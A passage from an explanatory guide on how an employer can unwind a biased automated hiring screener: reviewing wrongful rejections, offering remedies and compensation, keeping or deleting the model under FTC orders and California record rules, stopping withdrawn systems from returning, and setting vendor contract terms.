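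As with the random sample of rejected applicants, the reviewers should not know what the screener decided. Mixing in some applications that passed keeps reviewers from inferring the decisions and shows whether they are stricter or more lenient than usual.

A known cause and a saved copy of the old version can make the review much shorter. The call-centre employer knows that the May update caused its gap, so it can run May's 1,000 applications through the version from before the update. On its reference applications, the update had reversed 46 of 200 decisions, or 23%. If the same share applies in May, the results might look like this:

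| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applied in May | 500 | 500 |
| Passed under the faulty version | 150 | 200 |
| Would have passed under the old version | 200 | 200 |
| Rejected in May, but the old version would have passed them | 95 | 45 |
| Passed in May, but the old version would have rejected them | 45 | 45 |

The update rejected 140 people whom the old version would have passed, including 45 men. An estimate based on the gap in pass rates counted only 50 women and none of the men. Recruiters can read the 140 files in about 12 hours, compared with 54 hours for all 650 rejections. They should still sample the other 510, because the old version made mistakes too. The employer should not change the results of the 90 people who passed only because of the update, since they did nothing wrong.

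### When somebody else has the job

By the time a review ends, the employer has often filled the job. Dismissing the new hire would only wrong another person. If the vacancy is still open, the employer should pause the appointment for a few days and interview the people it wrongly rejected.

Otherwise the employer can follow the exam case and offer an interview for the next similar vacancy, like a deferred university place, or an interview for a different job now, like a place on an alternative course. A call centre that hires every month can do this easily. The employer should add these interviews to its usual number, so that new applicants don't lose interviews because of its mistake. For someone who applied for a senior post that opens once in ten years, a promise about the next vacancy is worth very little, and money may be the only real remedy.

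The amount is hard to work out because most people who pass a screener still don't get the job. Suppose the employer in the larger example hired one in ten of those who passed, which is 60 people from the first group and 90 from the comparison group. If 900 people from each group had competed for the same 150 jobs, each group would have won about 75. The first group therefore lost about 15 jobs, not 300. If each job was worth $16,000 to the person who missed it, the total loss is $240,000, or $100 for each of the 2,400 people rejected.

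An equal payment gives most people money for a job they would not have got and gives the 15 far too little. Paying only those who sue, as Arkansas did, is worse, because compensation then depends on finding a lawyer. A reasonable compromise is a small payment to everyone the fault affected and a larger one to those found suitable in the review. An employer facing legal claims needs legal advice before offering either payment.

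An employer that can't resolve the old decisions from written records can offer candidates a new assessment. England let students who were unhappy with their grades sit exams that autumn, but A-level results did not arrive until December 17, too late for a course that had started in September. A short work-sample test takes less time, and its result doesn't depend on the withdrawn software or the recruiters who used it.

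### Deleting the model or keeping the evidence

Some regulators make companies delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to watch shoppers, to delete images and the models built from them, and banned it from using the technology for five years. A company that deleted only the images could keep using the models built from them.

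Neither case involved hiring, where employers have strong reasons to keep records. California's four-year record-keeping rule, which took effect in October 2025, covers the data that goes into and comes out of an automated hiring decision. An employer that deletes everything on the day it withdraws a screener could break that rule. It would also be unable to review its rejections, and a court might suspect it of destroying evidence.

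The duties to delete data and to keep records conflict less than they seem to. Deletion orders cover data that a company should not have collected or used in that way, and they commonly allow it to keep material that another law or a pending lawsuit requires. An employer doesn't normally have to delete a lawfully built screener that turned out to be biased. If an order and a record-keeping rule do conflict, the employer should ask the agency for written instructions before deleting anything.

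The employer can take the model out of use and keep one sealed copy. Two named people control access, a log records each time anyone opens the copy, and the copy has a deletion date. In California, that date should be at least four years after the last decision, and later if a complaint or lawsuit is still open. Saving the scores without the model is cheaper, but then nobody can test how the model would have scored a corrected application.

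Keeping the archive also carries a risk, because it holds personal details of thousands of applicants who were not hired. The employer should therefore store it separately from its recruitment database and delete it on time.

### How withdrawn systems return

A product can remain in use elsewhere after one customer drops it. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would happen. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the software, the company changed its name to Geolitica. It still had contracts with dozens of other US cities, many of which the public had not known about. In 2023 SoundThinking, another police-technology company, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and Johnson and colleagues report that SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software. An organization that withdraws a tool can also build a similar one itself, as Amazon did after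 dropping its résumé scorer.

An employer that changes vendors may get the same model under another name, since several products can run on one underlying model. The employer can check by running its reference applications through the new product and comparing the results with the old ones. When the withdrawn screener was run twice on the same 200 files, its results differed on about 4. If the new product's results differ from the old screener's on only five, it is probably the same system or a closely related one. Two good screeners will also agree on many easy cases, so the employer should pay most attention to the files that the old one got wrong. If the new product also marks people down for gaps between jobs, changing vendors hasn't fixed that problem.

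Old decisions can also carry the fault into a new model. Suppose the employer trains a replacement on its records of who advanced, including those from May. In those records, 95 women whom the old version would have passed appear as rejected, so the replacement can learn to mark down career gaps. The employer should leave out the affected period or use the reviewers' new judgments. Removing the score column isn't enough, because the scores determined who advanced and who was rejected. Ehsan and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook, which stopped using its face-recognition system while models trained on the same data remained.

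Recruiters' habits are harder to remove. After two years of rejecting people with career gaps because the software did, they may go on doing it by hand. In the months after the withdrawal, the employer can check for this by comparing recruiters' pass rates for applicants with and without gaps.

### Contract terms for leaving a vendor

An employer can carry out several of these steps only if the vendor cooperates, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs. When Arkansas settled over its home-care software, the state paid the whole amount and the vendor paid nothing. A hiring contract should include terms like these:

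| Term | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The employer may suspend the score at once, and fees stop after 30 days | Keeping a faulty screener because the year's fee is already paid |
| The employer may leave without penalty if the screener breaches a limit agreed before launch | A long argument over whether the fault is serious enough |
| The vendor hands over each applicant's inputs, score, version and cut-off in a format that other software can read | Losing the evidence when the account closes |
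| The vendor can rerun every version used for at least four years | Scores that nobody can reproduce |
| The vendor helps to rescore past applicants, and pays for it if its own update caused the fault | A review that the employer can't afford |
| After the handover, the vendor deletes its stored scores and confirms this in writing | Old results counting against people when they apply again |
| The vendor may not train other products on the employer's decisions without permission | The fault spreading to other employers |
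| The vendor gives notice of a sale, a new product name or a change of underlying model | The same system returning unnoticed |

The deletion term needs an exception for records that the vendor must keep by law or for a pending case. A small employer may not get every term from a large vendor. The most important are the handover of records and the right to suspend, because without them the employer can't investigate a fault or stop it.

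The employer should also test the handover before launch. It can ask the vendor to export 20 trial applications and then reproduce their scores from the exported files. A vendor that fails this test while competing for the contract is unlikely to manage the same task for 3,000 applications after losing it.
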